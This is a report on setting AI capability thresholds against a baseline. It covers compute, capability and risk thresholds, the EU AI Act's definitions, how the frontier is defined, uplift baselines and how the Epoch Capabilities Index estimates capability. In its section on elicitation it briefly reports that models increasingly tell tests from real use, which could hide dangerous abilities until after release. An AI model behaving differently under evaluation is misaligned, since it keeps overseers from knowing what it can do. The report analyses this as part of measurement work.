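# Setting AI capability thresholds against an independently estimated baseline

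## Fixed thresholds, relative thresholds and the need for a baseline

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a duty, a restriction or a review begins. For instance, a rule might require outside testing of any model that can break into a well-defended computer network on its own. AI companies write such thresholds into their safety policies, and legislators have started to write related ones into law. Most are fixed thresholds, each a number or an ability that stays the same until someone amends it. Others are relative thresholds, set at some distance (the margin) from a reference point that moves (the baseline), such as the best existing model, the best model that anyone can download, or the past pace of progress. No one can apply a relative threshold without an estimate of the baseline, and a different estimate can change whether the rule covers a model.

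Thresholds are common in regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, treats a threshold as a simple rule that puts whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity under more scrutiny. For example, the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The quantity is easy to choose for banks and can be read off a balance sheet, but for AI models it is not easy to choose or measure. The main candidates are compute, capability and risk.

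### Compute, capability and risk

Legislators first based thresholds on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts by default as posing "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, or about a week's work for 53,000 such chips. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

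Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, the calculation takes little effort, and the firms that supply the computing power can check it. But it is only a proxy for risk, since a large model can be harmless and a small one dangerous. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, want them mainly as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

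A capability threshold depends instead on what the model can do. This is the most common type in companies' safety policies, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. Capabilities indicate danger more directly than training compute does, but they are much harder to measure, and the results arrive only during or after training, when the developer has already spent the money. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) polled 166 experts and defined a capability threshold for them as a level of capability together with adequate safeguards, but warned that other people use the term for the level of capability alone. That second definition is more useful because it leaves open what should happen when a model reaches the threshold.

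A risk threshold goes all the way to the harm. It limits the probability and severity of damage, as aviation regulators do when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. Take some invented numbers. A thousand attempts, a success rate of 2 per cent and $5 million of damage per success come to $100 million a year. If a new model lifts the success rate to 3 per cent, the total becomes $150 million, and the model's contribution is the extra $50 million. The arithmetic is trivial and the inputs are not. AI has nothing like aviation's record of past failures, and when Anterola and colleagues tried the method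 on biological weapons they found too little evidence to support any number at all.

The quantity a threshold measures affects which models a rule covers. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber ability, in its April 2025 framework, depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, depends on how much additional harm would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could pass OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

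### How fixed numbers go out of date

One problem with a fixed compute threshold is that it becomes too low over time. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers dozens. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market with an officially reported figure above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a few more that exceeded it by outside estimates. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above that threshold by April 2025, and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. It forecasts that the number above 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from 2 to between 45 and 148. Not all of these models would fall under the AI Act, which does not apply to models that nobody offers in Europe.

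The same number also becomes too high, because better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. A new model can stay under 10²⁵ FLOP and still match an older one that needed more. Refinements after the main training run widen the gap, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from this later stage, which includes letting models use more computing power while they work out an answer. Counting the arithmetic in the initial training run captures little of this.

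A regulator has to raise the threshold to keep the number of covered models steady, but lower it to keep covering the same level of capability.

A fixed threshold on ability itself avoids only the part of the problem that comes from more efficient training. If it is set at what the best model can do today, unremarkable models will still pass it in a few years. Whether that is a fault depends on what the rule is for. If the ability is dangerous in itself, the thirtieth model to have it may be as dangerous as the first, and the threshold should stay where it is unless, as Heim and Koessler add, society has meanwhile become better at defending itself. If the rule exists to put the newest and least understood models under scrutiny, a fixed threshold gradually stops distinguishing them from other models.

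Officials can amend the number, and both the AI Act and the 2023 order required them to keep it current. The alternative is a threshold that changes by rule. Heim and Koessler mention one possibility, a threshold that is always one tenth the size of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a rule of this kind would cover. Their median held steady at 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, though the range was wide, from 6 to 35.

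*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which draws on bank regulation, adds another argument for a moving threshold: companies can deliberately stay just below a fixed one, and would find it harder to time their releases around one that moves. This argument rests on an analogy with banks, not on evidence about AI developers. Developers may also try to game a moving threshold, since those close to it gain from a slightly higher estimate of the leading model's capability.

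### A worked example

Suppose three models are scored on a scale of ability from 0 to 100. Model A scores 72, Model B 64 and Model C 50. A fixed rule covers every model above 60, and a relative rule covers every model within 10 points of the best. Model A is the best, so the relative rule starts at 62, and both rules cover A and B but not C. Then a developer releases Model D, which scores 80.

| Model | Score | Above 60, before D | Above 60, after D | Within 10 of the best, before D | Within 10 of the best, after D |
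|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| B | 64 | covered | covered | covered | not covered |
| C | 50 | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| D | 80 | – | covered | – | covered |

The fixed rule now covers three models, and that number will keep growing. The relative rule still covers two, because its threshold has risen to 70 and B now falls below it. B itself hasn't changed, so if it could help an amateur attack a hospital's computers last week, it still can. Yet its developer no longer has the duty, because a competitor launched a new model.

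Suppose a second laboratory tests D with better tools and gets 84. Under the fixed rule, D is treated the same, since both its scores are far above 60. Under the relative rule, the threshold rises to 74, so A, at 72, now falls below it, although nobody has retested A. An error in the leading model's score can therefore cause any model near the relative threshold to be misclassified.

### Measuring the baseline

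In the example the baseline is the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Rules and proposals define the frontier differently, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no single agreed definition. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, whose definition they compare with their own, includes any model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The AI Act also defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A rule that uses the term "frontier" must also specify whether unreleased models count, because a developer might have used Model D internally for months before releasing it.

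A rule can use a different baseline, such as the best open-weight model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run.

Scores for any of these usually come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, or from an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that these scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. Any task precise enough to put in a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to optimise for, which inflates scores. A model may also fail a task for an incidental reason, such as a tool that does not load.

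Test scores therefore depend heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Differences in elicitation are one reason two competent laboratories could give D an 80 and an 84. More effort does not always reveal everything a model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

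The estimator is the body that produces the official or accepted figure for the baseline. Developers could estimate the baseline themselves, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a discouraging precedent from New York, where companies decided for themselves whether an earlier AI rule applied to them and few showed any sign of complying. Schuett and colleagues asked experts about 98 statements, and the experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

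Four organisations outside the companies already do work that an estimator would need. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps public databases of AI models and computes the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit, tests frontier models and is best known for measuring how long a task they can complete on their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests advanced models for the federal government. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is much better funded, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

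### Three separate decisions

People debating relative thresholds tend to conflate three decisions: what the baseline is, how large the margin should be, and what should happen when a model crosses the threshold.

Finding the baseline is mainly a matter of measurement. Once a rule has named its reference point, such as the best released model, some estimates of that model's capability are more accurate than others, and more testing should bring people closer to agreement on, for example, whether D should score 80 or 84. But someone first has to choose the reference point and the tests, and measurement alone doesn't settle those choices. An index weighted towards mathematics may well rank the same models differently from one weighted towards hacking.

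In the example, widening the margin from 10 points to 20 lowers the threshold from 70 to 60 and makes B subject to the rule again. No test can settle which margin is right, because the choice depends on how a regulator weighs the burden on a harmless model against the danger of missing a harmful one. Brundage and colleagues observe that different parties will tolerate these two errors to different degrees. Heim and Koessler describe the same trade-off for compute thresholds. A threshold above the current frontier concentrates on the few models most likely to bring surprises, but may miss risky models below it. A threshold below the frontier leaves a wide margin of safety, but burdens companies whose models may turn out to pose little risk.

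The consequence of crossing a threshold is also a policy choice, and a contested one. The developer might have to notify a regulator, submit the model to an outside test or halt the release. Most of the experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues wanted companies to disclose that a model had crossed a threshold, but they did not agree on what else the companies should do. The more severe the consequence, the less error the measurement can have. A four-point error matters little if the developer only has to fill in a form, but a developer that has to shelve a product has strong reason to contest the measurement.

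The baseline estimate, the margin and the duties are easy to confuse because changing any of them can produce the same result. Someone who wants Model A left alone can argue that D scored 84, that the margin should be 7 points rather than 10, or that the duties are too heavy for a model like A. A laboratory could check only the claim about D's score. An estimator that also sets the margin is making policy, and its skill at testing gives it no special authority to do so. An official who adjusts the estimate to get the coverage she wants is also making policy, and readers can't detect the adjustment from the published figure.

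## What the baseline can refer to

Drafters who tie a threshold to "the current frontier" have to decide which models make up the frontier. It could be the single best model or an average of several, and it could include or exclude models that only their developers can use. There could be one frontier overall or a separate one for each dangerous ability. The drafters could also fix the reference point at a past year. Each of these choices changes which developers have duties.

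### One model or several

In the worked example, D was the best model with a score of 80, so the relative threshold was 70 and Model B, at 64, had no duties. If the drafters had instead used the average of the three best models, D, A and B, the baseline would be 72 and the threshold 62, so B would have duties again. Averaging also reduces the effect of an error in any one model's score. If a second laboratory gives D 84, a threshold based on the best model rises by four points, but one based on the average rises by only 1.3.

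Averaging also has a weakness, because the average can rise even when nobody has advanced the state of the art. If D's developer released two slightly weaker variants that scored 79 and 78, the three best models would all come from one company, the threshold would rise to 69, and the duties would no longer apply to B. Counting only each developer's best model would prevent this.

A rule can also refer to a ranking. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A ranking by capability would not require agreement on the leader's exact score, since D comes first with either 80 or 84. But the scores of the models in 20th and 21st place may differ by less than the error in the tests, and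 a rule covering the top 20 would exclude the 21st even if it is dangerous.

### Released models or all models

Suppose D's developer already had the model internally before the launch. The table shows how the relative rule, with its 10-point margin, applies to the other three models under different definitions of the frontier.

| Definition of the frontier | Baseline | Threshold | Which of A, B and C have duties |
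|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model, before D's launch | 72 | 62 | A and B |
| Best model of any kind, before D's launch | 80 | 70 | A |
| Best released model, after D's launch | 80 | 70 | A |
| Average of the three best released models, after D's launch | 72 | 62 | A and B |

Counting unreleased models raises the baseline, which perversely lets B's developer escape its duties sooner because of a model it has never seen. Outsiders can't test that model, so one company's private claim about its own product could determine what its competitors must do. But leaving out unreleased models may put the official baseline well below what the best laboratories can already do.

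Whether D should count towards the baseline is separate from whether its developer should have duties before launch. A rule could require tests of D while it is still internal but leave D out of the baseline until someone independent has scored it.

The AI Act mostly deals with released models. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count internal use as placing on the market when a company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or when that use affects the rights of people in the Union. A company that answers customers' questions with a model it never sells would probably meet this test, while one that only runs experiments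 on a model would not.

The Commission may also know about a model long before the public does. A provider, the company that places a model on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the compute threshold. Developers plan in advance how much compute they will use, so the notification can be due before training starts. At that stage, though, the Commission would have only an estimate of compute and perhaps a forecast of test results, which are weak evidence for a baseline.

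### One overall level or one per domain

An overall score can hide a model's strength in one field. Suppose Model B scores 64 overall, 16 points behind the leader, but 85 in biology, where Model D scores only 78. B has no duties under an overall baseline, even though it would be the leader under a biology baseline.

Developers already treat the main dangers separately. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Developers often start with another kind of baseline, comparing a new model with an earlier one that they judged safe enough to release. If the new model does consistently worse than the earlier one on biology tests, they can usually conclude that it is also safe enough in biology.

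General tests still have some use, because skill in mathematics and scientific reasoning tends to go with skill in specialised fields. But the Frontier Model Forum warns against relying on them alone. A model that scores below the frontier on general benchmarks may need thorough testing if it has gained an ability that could help someone in a biology laboratory. Other new abilities, such as handling longer documents, may be commercially valuable without adding much danger.

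Separate baselines therefore fit dangerous abilities better, but an estimator then has to produce and defend several figures. The duties should be separate too, since a lead in biology is no reason to make a developer test for hacking. The AI Act instead classifies the model as a whole.

### The AI Act's moving definition

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A general-purpose model that has them counts as posing systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

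Read literally, this definition has no margin. If "the most advanced models" meant only the best one, D would be the only model in the example with high-impact capabilities, and A would have lost that status the day D came out. The plural suggests a group. How far a model can trail the best one and still qualify then depends on the size of the group, which the definition doesn't specify.

Article 51 adds an easier test to apply, presuming that a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model that it finds equivalent in capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the quality and size of the training data.

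Reach, or how widely people use a model, also matters. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the JRC, gives the example of bias, which becomes a systemic problem when very many people use the same model. Because reach involves no comparison with the frontier, a popular model could in principle stay under the stricter rules long after better models had overtaken it.

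The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact capabilities to change as models improve. A provider that argues its model falls short of this level bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, based on how far its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and on its actual or forecast benchmark results. It could therefore reach different conclusions about two equally capable models if their providers notified it two years apart.

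In practice, the duty to notify still depends mostly on the fixed number. The Commission can change that number, or add benchmarks, through a delegated act, a legal measure that amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. Until it does, a provider must notify only if its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or if it makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. If a model matched the leaders with less compute, its provider would not have to notify, and the Commission would have to find and designate the model.

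Article 51 requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but progress has been slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

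The delay matters more now that the Commission can enforce the rules. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed some duties for high-risk systems, but it left those for general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Since 2 August the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

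Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Without regular reviews, a higher threshold would only help temporarily, since Kumar and Manning expect dozens of models to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the trend in compute across leading models. That would make it less sensitive to one unusually large training run than a threshold tied to the largest run to date.

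### Measuring "the most advanced"

In a different study for the JRC, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) try to measure capability directly. They combine a model's results from several benchmarks and compare the total with that of a reference model. In their example, they express each of four benchmark results as a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a weight: 2.60 for MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), 3.27 for GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), 2.30 for MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and 1.98 for HumanEval (programming). The model's score is the sum of these products minus 5.25. The weights come from a statistical analysis of more than 30 models. The reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose score of 0.99 becomes the threshold.

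A hypothetical model that got 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 50 per cent on each of the next two tests and 85 per cent on HumanEval would score 1.04, so it would have high-impact capabilities. If it got 45 per cent instead of 50 on GPQA-diamond, it would score 0.87 and fall short.

The choice of reference model matters even more. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority, which would make it on legal, policy and risk grounds. GPT-4o was about a year old when their study appeared. They also mention OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as possible references. Both are stronger models, and using either would have raised the threshold and exempted more developers.

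They propose updating the tests and the threshold every six months. The new threshold should fall between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest model outside that group. But this is circular, since the authority must already know which models belong in the group before it can set the threshold. The formula can help the authority apply a decision about the baseline consistently, but only once the authority has made that decision some other way.

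Older models could lose their status at each update, which Hobbhahn and colleagues accept as a consequence of the Act's definition. This fits poorly with the Commission's guidelines, which require a provider to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life. A provider's duties could lapse after a year of full compliance because other companies had improved their models.

The proposal represents its authors' views and doesn't bind the Commission. It measures only general ability, and Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding tests would be no use for assessing biological ability. Its choice of tests also dated quickly. In 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval could no longer distinguish between leading models.

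### Existing tools and frozen years

Companies' thresholds for biological weapons often use a different kind of baseline, based on what a person could do without the new model. The extra help the model gives is called uplift. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the wording its member companies used as of May 2025. Anthropic compared full access to its model with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021, and Amazon's was other publicly available research or tools, without a specified year.

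The baseline year can affect which AI tools are included. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so OpenAI's baseline excludes it, while Anthropic's might include early chatbots, depending on what counts as an online resource. A baseline also needs more than a date. Anthropic specified attackers with a basic scientific or technical background, funding and up to a year to work.

The Frontier Model Forum freezes the baseline year to avoid a "shifting goalpost". Suppose that novices with the resources of 2023 can complete 10 per cent of the steps in a harmless laboratory task that resembles weapons work. Three successive models raise the figure to 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and each becomes an everyday tool before the next is released. Suppose also that a company treats an uplift of 15 percentage points as significant.

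| Model | Novices' success | Uplift over the tools of the day | Uplift over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Third | 40% | 10 points | 30 points |

No model crosses the threshold when the baseline is the tools available at the time, although novices end up four times as successful as they were at the start. The second model crosses it when the baseline is 2023. A current baseline can therefore hide a large increase in danger that happens in small steps.

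The objection to a frozen year is that it goes out of date. Suppose a fourth model also brings novices to 40 per cent. That is 30 points above what they could do in 2023, but no improvement on what they can do today. If attackers can already use the third model freely, holding back the fourth protects nobody. The test also becomes artificial, because researchers have to keep the comparison group away from AI tools that are now part of ordinary search engines and office software. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a frozen year may prove too inflexible as the wider risk changes, and regards the right baseline as an open question.

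This objection counts against using a frozen year as the only basis for deciding on a single release. It is weaker against using one to track the total danger AI has added, which governments need to know to decide how much to spend on defences. A company could report both figures from one trial by adding a second comparison group.

Freezing the baseline at a particular year also means nobody has to keep estimating it, which in effect turns a relative threshold into a fixed one. Developers still have to decide how much uplift is too much. The companies wrote "significant", "meaningful" or "material", none of which specifies a margin that an outsider could check. A baseline of current public tools, unlike a frozen one, has to include the best open-weight model, so one company's release can weaken everyone else's duties.

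### Hard cases

In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to vetted partners. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic did this to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Whether such a model counts as released depends on the definition. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it to another company in the EU in the course of business, even for free, so supplying one European partner could be enough. The Frontier Model Forum defines the frontier by comparing new models only with widely deployed ones, so a model open only to selected partners would never join the comparison group, however long they used it.

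A strong model that its developer uses only internally is an even harder case. If the company uses it only for research, the AI Act does not cover it. If engineers use it to write software that the company sells, whether the Act applies depends on whether the model is essential to providing that software, and the company could argue that it only saves time.

Suppose D's developer sells two versions. The public one refuses most hacking requests and scores 55 on a hacking test, while approved security firms get a version without those refusals that scores 80. The European Commission treats a provider's later development of the same trained model as one model, and it doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for exemption. On that approach, 80 is the right figure. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises testers to check whether a low score reflects inability or refusal. But if the baseline is meant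 to show what the public can already do, 55 is the better figure, though it becomes too low once people learn to get around the safeguards.

Under the guidelines, another company that makes the second version generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold is relative, with the original model as the baseline. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

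Finally, suppose that the developer withdraws D a month after launch. If only models on sale count, the baseline drops from 80 to 72, the threshold drops from 70 to 62, and B's developer regains the duties it lost a month earlier. If the baseline is the highest score on record, nothing changes. The word "recorded" in Article 3(64) favours the second reading, though the definition doesn't mention withdrawal. But if D stays in the baseline, outside testers can no longer run it on new benchmarks, and its old score becomes harder to compare with later ones. Open-weight models avoid this problem because their developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Drafters could also require a model to be available for a minimum period before it counts. A 12-month waiting period would stop a brief launch from moving the threshold, but the baseline would always be at least a year out of date.

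## Turning test scores into one capability level

Once drafters have chosen the baseline models, an estimator has to give each one a capability score. No single benchmark works for long, because models often go from failing a benchmark to near-perfect scores within a few years, or even months. Different models have also often taken different tests. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to combine these patchy results on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind paid for that study and employs two of its five authors, though according to Epoch AI's *Overview* the index belongs entirely to Epoch AI.

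### One formula for models and tests

The method is a variant of item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. A mark of 60 per cent on a hard exam may show more ability than 80 per cent on an easy one, but examiners can only tell how hard an exam is from the marks of students whose ability they must judge from other exams. The technique therefore estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, by finding the values that best explain all the marks. CAISI has also used item response theory to compare the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models.

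In the ECI, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The score a model should get on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should get 50 per cent. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, called a logistic function, which approaches 100 per cent as C rises above D and zero as C falls below it. For example, if a benchmark has difficulty 150 and slope α of 0.2, then α(C − D) for a model at 155 is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent. A model at 145 should get about 27 per cent.

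The steeper the slope, the more a small difference in capability changes the score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI.

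An estimator uses the formula backwards, working from scores to capability. Suppose a model gets 73 per cent on the benchmark with difficulty 150, and 45 per cent on a harder one with difficulty 160 and slope 0.1. Taken alone, the first score implies a capability of 155 and the second implies 158. No single value fits both, so the estimator picks the one that minimises the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, which is about 155.9. This is closer to 155 because the first benchmark is steeper, so a wrong capability value produces a bigger miss there.

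In practice the difficulties and slopes are also unknown, so Ho and colleagues had to estimate them, along with the models' capabilities, from 1,324 scores across 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their program starts with the same values for every model and every benchmark, then adjusts them all together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. About four in five of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score, but the method still works if enough models were tested on more than one benchmark. If Model A was tested only on an old benchmark and Model D only on a new one, the scores of other models tested on both show how much harder the new one is, so A and D can still be compared.

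### Which scores go in

The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, from outside leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, from developers.

Epoch AI adjusts the scores before using them. On a test with four choices per question, a model that guesses gets 25 per cent on average, so Epoch AI rescales the results to make 25 per cent count as zero. A raw score of 70 per cent becomes 60 per cent. If a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for instance because testers gave it different amounts of time to think, Epoch AI takes the highest. This suits a baseline meant to show what a model can do, although it slightly favours models tested in more ways.

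Developers have an incentive to report only their best results, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards, both of which include results that are unfavourable to developers. Neither helps much if developers train their models towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models, and a threshold set above the best open-weight model would be too high.

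Choosing the benchmarks also means choosing their weights. The method uses each benchmark's average score, not the answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice even though no model's answers had changed, as Ho and colleagues point out. Using individual answers would fix the problem of split benchmarks, and Epoch AI did this for WeirdML in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, but many benchmarks have no published question-level results.

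### Anchoring the scale

Someone has to choose the capability scale's zero and unit, as with a temperature scale, because the test scores don't determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

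An ECI of 160 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. This is less of a problem for a relative threshold than for a fixed one, because a relative threshold is itself a distance between models. But if a legislator is going to write "within 10 points of the best" into a rule, a 10-point gap needs to always mean the same thing.

Epoch AI claims that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that anyone has such a scale for AI. Equal steps on the ECI are equal only because of the curve the statisticians chose. They could stretch the top of the scale and redraw the curves to match, which would keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. Both versions would predict the same scores, so the data would not show which was right.

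The same gap in ECI scores can correspond to very different gaps in METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete with a given reliability. METR estimates it using more than a hundred software tasks. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of about 5 points went with a doubling of the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. On that rough conversion, a 10-point margin separates a one-hour horizon from a four-hour one, but it also separates 10 hours from 40. Someone worried about how much work an AI agent can do unsupervised might reasonably think the second gap much larger.

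### How uncertain the number is

Ho and colleagues first drew error bars by finding how far they could move one model's estimated capability before the overall fit became 5 per cent worse. These bars show how tightly the scores constrain the estimate, but not the probability that the true capability lies within them. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which starts from wide initial assumptions and works out which combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes are plausible given the scores. A model's published ECI is its average over these combinations, and the 90 per cent interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5 per cent of its values.

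Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty interval because Epoch AI fixes their values. Their capabilities are as uncertain as those of other models, but the scale doesn't show this because it measures all other models relative to these two.

To apply a relative threshold, a regulator needs to know how uncertain the gap between two models is. Readers can't work this out from two separate intervals, because an error in a benchmark's difficulty may shift both models' estimates in the same direction and leave the gap unchanged. The estimator could calculate the share of the plausible combinations that put Model B within 10 points of the leader. If 55 per cent did, the regulator would know that the classification was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

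Even a well-calculated confidence interval leaves out some errors. According to *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025), the intervals researchers report mostly reflect the limited number of questions.

 

The ECI's intervals also account for scatter in each benchmark's results. But if the testing software lowers the scores of one company's models on every benchmark, the intervals for those models will be too low, however narrow they are.

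### Saturated tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get almost everything right. The table shows the capability implied by each score on the benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, and how much one more percentage point would raise that estimate.

| Score | Implied capability | Effect of one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150.0 | +0.2 |
| 73% | 155.0 | +0.3 |
| 90% | 161.0 | +0.6 |
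| 95% | 164.7 | +1.2 |
| 98% | 169.5 | +3.5 |

On a test of 100 questions, a lucky guess or a badly worded question can change the score by one percentage point. Near the middle of the scale, that moves the capability estimate by only 0.2 points. Between 98 and 99 per cent, it moves the estimate by 3.5 points, which is roughly three months of progress if the best models gain 15 points a year.

Combining benchmarks reduces the damage from saturation. Near the top of a benchmark's curve, a wide range of capabilities would produce nearly the same score, so a saturated benchmark has little influence on the fit. But the estimate then depends on whatever harder benchmarks remain. This affects the best model most, since it is the first to run out of difficult questions. The estimate of Model C's capability may therefore be quite precise and the estimate of Model D's much less so, although everyone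 else's threshold depends on D's.

At the other extreme, almost every model scores near zero on new, very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their method overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that mixing easy and hard questions in one benchmark covers a wider range of capability but leaves fewer questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. As a safeguard, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10 and 90 per cent.

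### The software around the model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents the task, carries out the model's actions and determines what the model can remember between steps. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, show how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and with it Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long histories.

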